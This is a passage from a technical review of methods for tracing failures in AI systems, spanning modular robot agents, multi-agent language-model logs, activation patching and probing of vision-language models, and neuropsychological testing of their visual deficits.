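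| Capability | Where the expected output comes from | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A separate image-labelling model | 83.53–85.83% |
| Memory | A record of what earlier views contained | 81.30–83.64% |
| Planning | A near-optimal route based on the full map | 86.41–89.71% |
| Decision | The next move in the agent's own plan | 94.90–96.69% |

These high rates don't independently confirm that the blame was right, because the same oracles assign the blame and make the repair. CanTest blames a capability only if correcting it has already turned the failure into a success, so repeating the same correction should work every time. The shortfall suggests that the repeated runs varied or that the repair procedure was somewhat different. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the first three capabilities to errors that spread to later decisions. That may explain why decision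 errors were easier to repair, but not why a correction worked once and then failed.

Another problem with the planning oracle is that it doesn't evaluate the planner on the input the planner received. Suppose an agent misses a green door and plans a sensible route through the rooms it knows about. CanTest compares this route with one based on the full map, so it can count the plan as an error. Giving the agent the perfect route may then make the run succeed, even though the missed door caused the failure. The decision oracle avoids this problem because it checks only whether the agent's move followed its plan.

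The method's dependence on a simulator also limits where engineers can use it. A household robot doesn't have a complete map of every home or a reliable record of what each camera image contains. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that moving the oracles to the physical world would be difficult. They suggest having people check a few important outputs, or training models to imitate the oracles from records of real runs. The first option seems more reliable, because a trained oracle could make the same mistakes as the robot.

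CanTest still supports a limited version of premise 5. An observer who knows what each part should have produced and can rerun the task can usually find a correction that works. Whether this shows that the corrected part caused the failure depends on how much extra information the correction supplied.

### Scoring parts without the right answers

In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) tried to do without correct answers. Their method alters an input in a way that shouldn't change the result and checks whether each part's output stays consistent. They tested it on a rail inspection system in which a detector finds objects such as signals and speed signs. The detector sends certain objects to one of five classifiers, which might read the speed limit on a sign, for example.

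The researchers took photographs of railway scenes and added effects such as fog, snow and blur. The detector passed if it found no new objects, kept the same labels and put its boxes in nearly the same places. A classifier passed if its answer stayed the same. SETA counts the whole system as failing if any part fails.

Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that blaming the first part that fails its check can be misleading, because an earlier part may have made a subtle error that its own check didn't catch. For example, the detector might move its box by a few pixels, which the rules allow. The classifier might then miss the edge of a digit and misread the sign. The classifier would be the first part to fail its check, even though the error began in the detector.

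SETA therefore adds up the results of many runs. If *d*ᵢ is the fraction of system failures in which part *i* was inconsistent, that part's share of the blame is

*d*ᵢ / Σⱼ *d*ⱼ.

Suppose that out of 100 failures, the detector is inconsistent in 80, the classifier in 40, and both in 20. The detector's share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, and the classifier's is 0.33.

This reduces the influence of any one misleading run, but it doesn't solve the problem of errors spreading from one part to another. If small shifts in the detector's boxes regularly change the classifier's answer, the classifier will keep getting blamed. SETA's scoring rules can make this worse, because they add to a part's score if that part runs on the original image but not on the altered one. When fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the sign classifier never runs, so it gets some of the blame for the detector's mistake.

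Consistency is also different from accuracy, because a detector that misses the same signal in clear weather and in fog is still consistent. SETA defines failure through checks on individual parts, so it can't detect cases where every part is consistent but the system combines their outputs wrongly.

In the rail experiment, only two of the five classifiers ran. The detector got the highest score under all ten effects in the published results. Under fog, it scored 0.45, while the speed-sign classifier scored 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. Chowdhury and D'Souza present these scores as shares of the blame, but shares should add up to 1, and the totals for each effect range from about 0.10 for one kind of noise to 1.05 for changes in brightness. The scores may instead be the rates at which each part was inconsistent.

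If the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the detector's share ranges from 42 to 68 per cent, so it is a reasonable place to start looking. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the detector runs on every image and has to satisfy several rules, while a classifier runs only when the detector calls it and has to satisfy one. The researchers didn't plant any known faults, so the experiment can't show how often the highest-scoring part was the real source.

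A simpler check tested SETA on three image classifiers whose accuracy could be measured. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the true figures, but it wrongly ranked a custom network as the worst instead of VGG16. It estimated 81.33 per cent for the custom network and 81.74 per cent for VGG16, when the true figures were 80.00 and 79.84. The mistake hardly matters in practice because the two were almost equally good. Still, small differences in the scores were unreliable even though the classifiers didn't depend on each other.

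Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational, not causal. An engineer could use them to decide which part to examine first, then try correcting that part.

### Agents that exchange readable messages

Systems made of several language-model agents seem easier to diagnose because the agents communicate in text that anyone can read. One agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third write code. If readable messages were enough, the faulty agent should be fairly easy to find.

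In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested how well failures in multi-agent systems can be traced, using Who&When, their collection of failure logs from 127 such systems. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time but the step that caused the failure only 14.2 per cent of the time. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

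Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 on the same collection. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at naming the step on short logs, which average 9 steps, with 52.38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 was best on longer logs, which average 29 steps, with 39.29 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent on both, with 66.67 per cent on the short logs and 82.14 per cent on the long ones.

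Picking a step at random would be right about 11 per cent of the time on a log of 9 steps and 3 per cent on a log of 29, so these models clearly extract useful information. But an engineer who relied on the best of them would still look at the wrong step in nearly half of the short logs and most of the long ones. The scores on the long logs all differ by multiples of 3.57 points, which suggests that they come from only 28 examples, and a difference of one example between two models means very little.

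The same researchers found that small models may hold more information about a failure than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple formula that scores each step from the model's internal values, on logs where people had marked the failing step. With Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the step in 14.29 per cent of the short logs, while the probe found it in 47.62 per cent. Training may explain part of the gap, because the probe could have learned where failures tend to occur in this collection. Even so, Zheng, Wu and colleagues raised the model's own score to 30.16 per cent by strengthening the link between the parts of the network that locate the failing step and those that produce the answer.

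*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on three multi-agent systems, models diagnosed failures significantly better when they had the complete record of a run, and better still when they could replay it. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests to decide whether a coding agent failed or its task was defective. With the best model, the judge's agreement with people was 0.833, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, which is close to how well people agree with each other. But the judge's question was broader than finding one faulty step, and weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's failures.

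Asking more judges can help too, as long as they work independently. In Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues' *POIROT* (2026), the agents that had worked on a task each reviewed what happened, then voted privately on the cause. This beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy. Linked errors can evidently make extra judges less useful, as they do with extra parts.

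### When the evidence includes images

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 270 failed runs of agents that use images as well as text, some operating a computer and others doing household tasks in a simulator. In one run, an agent filling in an expenses form misread a grade B as an A at step 26. It therefore applied the full allowance instead of 80 per cent at step 75, and entered too large an amount at step 83. Someone who examined only the final entry might have blamed the arithmetic instead of the misread image.

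The best system in the comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record and inspecting images. It scored 39.26 out of 100 for locating the source of the failure and 35.56 for classifying the error, but a much higher 75.71 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence. The location score includes partial credit for a range of steps that overlaps the correct range, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers.

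The gap was wider when the system had to explain how an error had spread. Its individual explanations usually fitted the record, scoring 84.92, but the links it drew between events scored only 2.91 when compared with those human annotators had marked. The second measure is strict, because a link counts only if both events match in step and stage and the direction is right. Still, an engineer should be careful with a convincing account of what went wrong, even if each sentence in it has some support.

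Removing all the images lowered the score for classifying the error by 6.73 points for failures that people could verify only by checking an image, but barely changed it for other failures. The agents' own descriptions of what they saw were no substitute for the images, because a description may contain the error that an engineer is looking for. This is a weakness of readable interfaces in general, since text can be clear but wrong, as the expenses agent's "A" was.

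Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps an agent recover. They returned five models to the point just before the error and told them what had gone wrong. The models completed the task 30.89 per cent of the time with a short diagnosis and 31.93 per cent with a detailed one. In one case, a model corrected the original mistake by finding a can on another table, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter.

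These rates are far below CanTest's, and much of the difference comes from how the errors were repaired. CanTest replaces a wrong output with the expected one, while the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had to turn an explanation into the right actions and could make new mistakes in the rest of the task. An engineer who can edit a part's output directly has an advantage over one who can only tell the system what it did wrong.

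### How often is there only one source?

Most of these experiments provide more evidence about premise 5 than about premise 4, because they assume that each failure has a single source. Each HINT test case contains one faulty piece of code. Annotators for Who&When had to choose one agent and one decisive step for every log. CanTest assigns each failure to exactly one capability, even when correcting any one of several would have worked. The tests for POIROT include some failures with more than one cause, but the researchers planted those faults themselves, so the proportion of such failures doesn't show how common they are in ordinary use.

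The Tempe crash shows why the count depends on the definition. If either a stable, correct label or a better rule about tracking history would have prevented the collision, the failure had two possible repairs and no single source. An investigator who always blamed the earliest error would choose the classifier, while one who looked for the easiest reliable repair might choose the rule, since a classifier will always make some mistakes.

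SETA collects almost all the data needed to measure how closely two parts' errors are linked, which would test premise 4 directly. Suppose its scores for changes in brightness are rates over the same set of images, with the detector inconsistent in 50 per cent of them and the speed-sign classifier in 35 per cent. If these inconsistencies were independent, both parts would be inconsistent in 17.5 per cent of the images. If both were inconsistent in close to 35 per cent, nearly all the classifier's inconsistencies would occur alongside the detector's, and fixing the detector might remove many of them. Chowdhury and D'Souza report only a total for each part, so their results can't distinguish between these cases.

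## Tracing failures inside jointly trained models

An engineer can compare the output of each of Apollo's modules, and of each of the navigation agents' four capabilities, with the correct output. Most vision-language models produce only long lists of numbers between the image and the answer. But researchers can record and change those numbers while the model runs, so they may be able to locate a failure even in a model designed without separate modules.

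### How activation patching works

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) followed visual information through several models, mainly Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another.

The model had three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object was relative to another (spatial relations), and saying where a single object was in the picture (localisation). Each task had a simple version, with 400 drawings of coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with natural images such as photographs.

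Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and its mirror image shows the cup on the right. The researchers ask the model the same question about both images and save its internal values for the mirror image. They then run the model on the original photograph and, at one layer, replace the values of one group of tokens with the saved ones. The group can be the image tokens, the question's text tokens, or the final token, from which the model produces its answer. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the model was relying on information in those tokens.

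The restoration score measures how far the answer moves:

score = (patched − original) / (mirror − original),

where each term is the probability that the model gives to "right". If that probability is 0.02 for the original photograph, 0.92 for the mirror image and 0.65 after patching, the score is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. A score of 0 means that the copied values had no effect, and a score of 1 means that they changed the answer completely.

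### Two routes through the same layers

Visual information can reach the final token by two routes. On the direct route, the final token attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens first attend to the image tokens, and the final token then attends to the question tokens.

To find out which route the model normally uses, Salazar and colleagues replaced the text tokens' values in every layer with those from the other picture and left the image tokens unchanged, so the two supported different answers. In separate tests, they blocked one route at a time and measured the change in accuracy.

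| Task | Answers that followed the patched text | Direct route blocked | Image-to-text step blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Relations, drawings | 98.0% | 0 | −10.5 |
| Localisation, drawings | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, natural images | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, natural images | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation, natural images | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

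In natural images, answers about recognition followed the image in 97 per cent of cases, while answers about spatial relations followed the text in 91 per cent. Patching one layer at a time showed that copying the image tokens changed answers about spatial relations only in the earlier layers. By the middle layers, the question's words already held the visual information.

The other results don't fit a division into a "what" route and a "where" route. For localisation, a "where" task, the model used the direct route with drawings but the text-mediated route with natural images, perhaps because it first had to find the right object among several. Recognition also moved towards the text-mediated route when the prompt listed the possible answers, although rewording the question without changing the task or the answer format made no difference. Both routes also use the same layers and weights,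 unlike the two experts in G²VLM.

The pattern was similar in two other model families, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5, except that LLaVA-1.5 also used the text-mediated route for localisation in drawings. The pattern also held in versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Salazar and colleagues tested only short answers to these three kinds of question, so longer tasks may involve other routes.

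### When a model switches to its backup route

Patching had shown that the model normally uses the direct route for recognition, yet blocking that route did not reduce recognition accuracy. The model evidently switched to the text-mediated route. An engineer with only the ablation results would have concluded that the direct route contributes nothing to recognition.

A further test showed that the text tokens alone contain enough information for the model to name an object. Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and copied in the text tokens' values from a run with the real picture. The model still named the object correctly for 82 per cent of natural images and 100 per cent of drawings. In normal use, the model mostly does not use this copy of the information to name objects.

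The direct route can also back up the route through text. With drawings, 98 per cent of answers about spatial relations followed the text, but blocking the step from image to text lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. The direct route may have taken over, or the information may have travelled through special formatting tokens, which the researchers did not block.

Researchers can therefore use ablation to see what a model could do without a route, and patching to see what it does with the route in place. Salazar and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about how visual information reaches the answer. They compare the effect to backup circuits in text-only language models, which usually make up for only part of the loss.

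One result for LLaVA-1.5 is harder to explain. Blocking the step from image to text reduced its recognition of drawn shapes from 100 per cent to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image. Yet in the patching tests, the model appeared to recognise shapes through the direct route, which the block left open. Either the direct route in that model depends on the text tokens in a way the patching tests did not detect, or the block disrupted more than the researchers intended.

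Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found a related case of one part compensating for another. In three models with CLIP encoders, they prevented image tokens from exchanging information with each other. This left each token with less context, but the language model could largely make up for the loss. A weakness in the visual features may therefore stay hidden until the model gets a question where the language model can't compensate, and the failure could then be attributed to either part.

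Patching has another limit as a diagnostic tool. Salazar and colleagues used only pairs of pictures that the model answered correctly, so their results describe how it succeeds. To study a failure, an engineer could copy in values from a similar picture on which the model succeeds, but those values carry the right answer. Copying the final token's values in the last layer would repair almost any failure, just as correcting a robot's last command would. Copying all the image tokens in the first layer amounts to showing the model a different picture. A successful patch shows that the information passes through that point, but the values it replaced may have been correct.

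### Swapping the vision encoder

Training on captions favours the gist of an image, so the encoder is an obvious place to look for the cause of a model's spatial mistakes. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this by swapping the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 while keeping the language model, data and training procedure the same. They compared CLIP with SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which also learned to generate images patch by patch. The standard design records only each patch's place in one long sequence, so they also trained versions that record its row and column. A longer paper by the same group, *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports the same spatial scores, so the two papers count as one experiment.

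The table shows four of the seven tests. CV-Bench 2D covers positions and counting, MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse, VSR covers spatial relations in photographs, and CountBenchQA covers counting.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | CV-Bench 2D | MMVP | VSR | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (original) | 49.0% | 57.7% | 55.8% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP | 41.2% | 43.3% | 54.9% | 58.1% |
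| SigLIP2 | 44.2% | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.2% |
| AIMv2 | 46.6% | 51.3% | 56.2% | 73.9% |
| AIMv2 with rows and columns | 43.2% | 56.0% | 60.3% | 71.9% |

Alam and colleagues conclude that spatial failures are "strongly coupled to the visual backbone", and they credit AIMv2 with the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D. In their own results, however, the original CLIP version scores best on that test, as well as on MMVP and a test with maps seen from above. AIMv2 improves counting by 27 points, so the choice of encoder matters for some tasks, but the results don't show that CLIP is the main cause of the model's spatial weakness.

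The experiment also changed more than the encoder. In the second stage of training, Alam and colleagues updated all the model's weights, so the language model adapted to each new encoder. The scores therefore compare whole systems, and a low score could mean that the encoder lacks spatial information or that the language model learned to use the encoder's output badly. Alam and colleagues also say that they still need to test the effect of image resolution, which they fixed at 256 × 256 pixels.

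### Information the model has but doesn't use

A more direct approach is to check whether the encoder's output already contains the right answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared open vision-language models with their encoders on six visual tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in two images. They read each encoder's answers from its features, without the language model. The full models did far worse than their encoders, often close to chance.

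Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. The first was that the visual information fades on its way through the model, but readouts at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The second was that the question was badly phrased, but tuning the prompt helped only a little. The third was that the language model doesn't use the information it receives. Training the language model alone brought a larger improvement than training the encoder or the connector alone.

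An earlier paper, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), reached a similar conclusion with simpler tests, such as whether two circles overlap. The models answered badly, even though small probes trained on the encoder's output could recover the information needed, both before and after the connector. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by training probes on the encoder, the connector and the language model's output, so an engineer can compare a model's answers with the information available at each stage.

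These studies locate the problem better than the encoder swaps do because they compare two stages of the same model on the same task. But a readout is built for one task, so unlike the model, it doesn't have to interpret the question or choose which of many visual details matter. The performance gap between the two therefore includes any errors the model makes in these steps.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often individual errors arise this way. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model called a red traffic light green, for example, they wanted to know whether its internal values had contained "red".

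Their probe takes each image token's values at each layer of the language model and uses them to rank the whole vocabulary, as the model does when it produces a word. The score is the share of competing words that rank below the right one, so if the right word is "red" and it ranks above nine of ten other colours, the score is 0.9. A simple classifier combines the scores from all the layers to predict whether the evidence is present. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and an error counts as "encoded but unused" only if both probes detect evidence.

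By this measure, 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's were cases of unused evidence. Since a probe can see evidence that isn't there, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound:

share unused ≥ 1 − (rate at which the probe finds nothing) / (rate at which it finds nothing when noise covers the object).

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6 per cent of errors. The published lower bound of 77.5 per cent implies that it found none in about 69 per cent of cases when the researchers added noise, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.69 is about 0.775. The bound assumes that the probe would find none at least that often if the evidence were missing, so it allows for the probe to wrongly detect evidence in up to about 31 per cent of such cases. For Qwen, the lower bound was 61.0 per cent.

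The probe also relies on information that the model lacks, because it is applied only inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, and it tests for the right answer by name. If the model attended to the wrong traffic light, this spatial error would be counted as unused evidence. The category may therefore include spatial errors as well as failures to report a colour.

The two categories also don't correspond to the encoder and the language model, because Veikherman and colleagues read the image tokens inside the language model's layers. If the evidence is missing there, the encoder may never have captured it, or the connector or an early layer may have lost it. Their method is therefore better at ruling out locations for the remaining errors than at identifying which part caused them.

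### What a "visual perception" label covers

Many failures in current models may come from vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They attributed 73 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent).

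Claude Fable 5.2, a language model, assigned these labels. For each of the 1,492 pairs of a question and a model that had failed it, Claude read one wrong response along with the question, the correct answer and any image, then chose a main cause. Kelly and colleagues assumed that the failing model's other wrong answers to the same question had the same cause. They spot-checked the labels but did not have people validate them.

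A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases and attributed 72 per cent of wrong answers to visual perception, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one judge. However, both judges are among the models tested, and they might both tend to label any mistake about a picture a perception error. The percentage attributed to perception also depends on the mix of questions, 58 per cent of which included an image.

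Even a perfectly applied label describes the answer, not the part of the model that caused it. If a model says there are four mugs when there are five, a judge can see that it miscounted but not whether the encoder merged two mugs or the language model misused good information, because both lead to the same answer. Veikherman and colleagues would count many such errors as unused evidence, so the 73 per cent and the 84.4 per cent don't contradict each other. The two figures also come from different models, and LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL are much older and smaller than most of those in Humanity's First Exam.

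The effect of extra reasoning offers some evidence about the cause of visual failures, but doesn't settle it. Kelly and colleagues counted how often a model got all 16 attempts right across four related questions. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell by 42.4 points for mathematics and rule-following but by only 3.1 points for vision. Extra reasoning evidently can't fix most visual failures, either because the information is missing or because the model's reasoning has no good way to access it.

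Repeated runs could help separate these cases without access to a model's internal values. Kelly and colleagues asked each question six times. On average, about half of the shortfall in the 16-attempt score came from questions a model always failed, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. An encoder normally gives the same output for the same image, and randomness enters later, when the language model chooses its words. If a model counts the mugs correctly in five runs out of six, the encoder probably supplied what it needed in the sixth as well. This inference is weaker when a lucky guess is likely. The half-and-half split also covers text questions, so it doesn't show how many visual errors occur only in some runs.

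*StateSight* (2026), a test of whether models can reconstruct spatial arrangements, also lists "wrong perception or reconstruction" of the image as the largest category of error. This category combines failures to see something with failures to work out the layout from what was seen. An engineer would want to tell these apart before deciding what to fix.

### Giving models a neurologist's tests

Neuropsychologists have long worked back from symptoms to causes. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) applied neuropsychological methods to three commercial models. They used 51 tests, ranging from comparing line lengths to naming objects from unusual angles. Of these, 29 came from clinical collections made for patients, and the rest were based on psychology experiments.

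Clinicians usually consider a patient impaired if he or she scores more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were impaired on 18 of 50 tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. All three recognised ordinary objects as well as people or slightly better, but had trouble comparing simple lines and shapes. For example, they could name letters and shapes printed separately but did much worse when the same items overlapped.

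These models date from 2024. Current ones are far better but still have some of the same difficulties. In Humanity's First Exam, 16 per cent of the failed combinations involved a partly hidden or overlapping object, such as keys bunched on a ring.

The models' profile doesn't match damage to either visual stream. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) quotes Storrs as saying that a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, D.F.'s condition. But people with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too, and the models don't. A few patients have shown a pattern like the models', but it is extremely rare.

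A model can also show a clear pattern of failures without having a damaged part. Storrs suggests that the pattern comes from the training data, because captions on the web name objects far more often than they describe the exact length or position of a line. In that case, there is no faulty component to find. The test scores can't confirm this explanation, and the companies don't give researchers access to the models' internal values. The groups of tests also differed in format, with most of the naming tasks testing object recognition, so part of the contrast may come from the kind of answer required.

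*Grid2Matrix* (2026) adapts the neurological term "agnosia" and bases its use on internal evidence. It applies "digital agnosia" to cases where fine spatial detail can be recovered from the encoder but only partly reaches the model's answer. It cites Goodale and Milner for the contrast between intact sensation and impaired perception. The comparison helps describe the failure, but it doesn't imply that the model has anything like a ventral stream that could be damaged.

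### Does locating a problem help to repair it?

Veikherman and colleagues tested whether their diagnosis predicts which errors can be repaired. In every layer, they increased the attention from every text token to the image tokens inside the object's box. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where the probes had detected evidence and 12 per cent of the rest.

The diagnosis was useful, since the repair worked about twice as often when the evidence was present. But it still failed in three quarters of those cases, so knowing that the evidence was there didn't tell the researchers how to get the model to use it. The repair also worked in 12 per cent of the cases where the probes found no evidence, although only redirecting attention shouldn't help if the evidence is missing. The probes probably missed some evidence, or the extra attention sometimes pushed the model to a new guess that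 happened to be right.

The repair also needed a person to mark the object in advance, and Veikherman and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, removed that requirement by using attention in the model's deeper layers to choose which parts of the image to highlight. Highlighting these parts improved accuracy in four families of models without any training. This suggests that the deeper layers had often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong.

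Salazar and colleagues' results suggest that such repairs should depend on the route that image information takes. Several existing methods increase the final token's attention to the image, which strengthens only the direct route. For questions about spatial relations, the final token mostly reads the text tokens, so strengthening the earlier step from image to text may work better. Salazar and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

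Retraining is another way to trace a failure. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training the language model helped most, which *Hidden in plain sight* presents as evidence that the language model is the bottleneck. This inference is reasonable when combined with the readouts, but the retraining result alone is weak evidence. The language model is usually by far the largest part, so training it changes many more weights. Training it may therefore help most even if the original weakness is elsewhere, because the language model may learn to compensate. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that models can also leave visual knowledge unused when they receive a task as text. Models that could solve a task from an image did worse on the text version, and training them on their own outputs helped them use their visual knowledge.

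All of these repairs followed from a rough diagnosis that the model had the information but didn't use it. None required the researchers to trace the failure to one faulty layer. Separate "what" and "where" parts wouldn't have made the repairs easier to choose, because a model can fail to use information it has about either a colour or a position.

### Comparing split and unsplit models directly

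These experiments show that researchers can learn something about failures in a model that wasn't designed with separate pathways. None of them compares a split model with an unsplit one, so they don't show whether separation would have made the failures easier to trace. Mirebrahimi and colleagues' networks for recognising and grasping objects would be a good starting point for that comparison, because the one-pathway and two-pathway versions had matched capacity. The researchers compared how the networks learned, but not how easy their failures were to diagnose.

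To test this directly, researchers would put the same faults into both versions and ask engineers, or a program, to find them without knowing what had been changed. The faults would have to be possible in both versions, which rules out damaging the "where" pathway, since a network with one pathway has no equivalent. Researchers could instead train both on the same wrong grasp points for mugs, or add the same amount of noise to whichever features contribute most to grasping.

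Scoring would also need to account for guessing. Someone choosing between two pathways will be right half the time by chance, while someone choosing among 20 layers will be right 5 per cent of the time. A fairer measure would be how often a repair at the chosen place restores the right answer, and how many other answers it spoils. The test should also include faults that affect both tasks, such as noise in the shared early layers. A split network might make faults in one pathway easier to find but still leave the engineer searching the pathways when the cause lies before the split.
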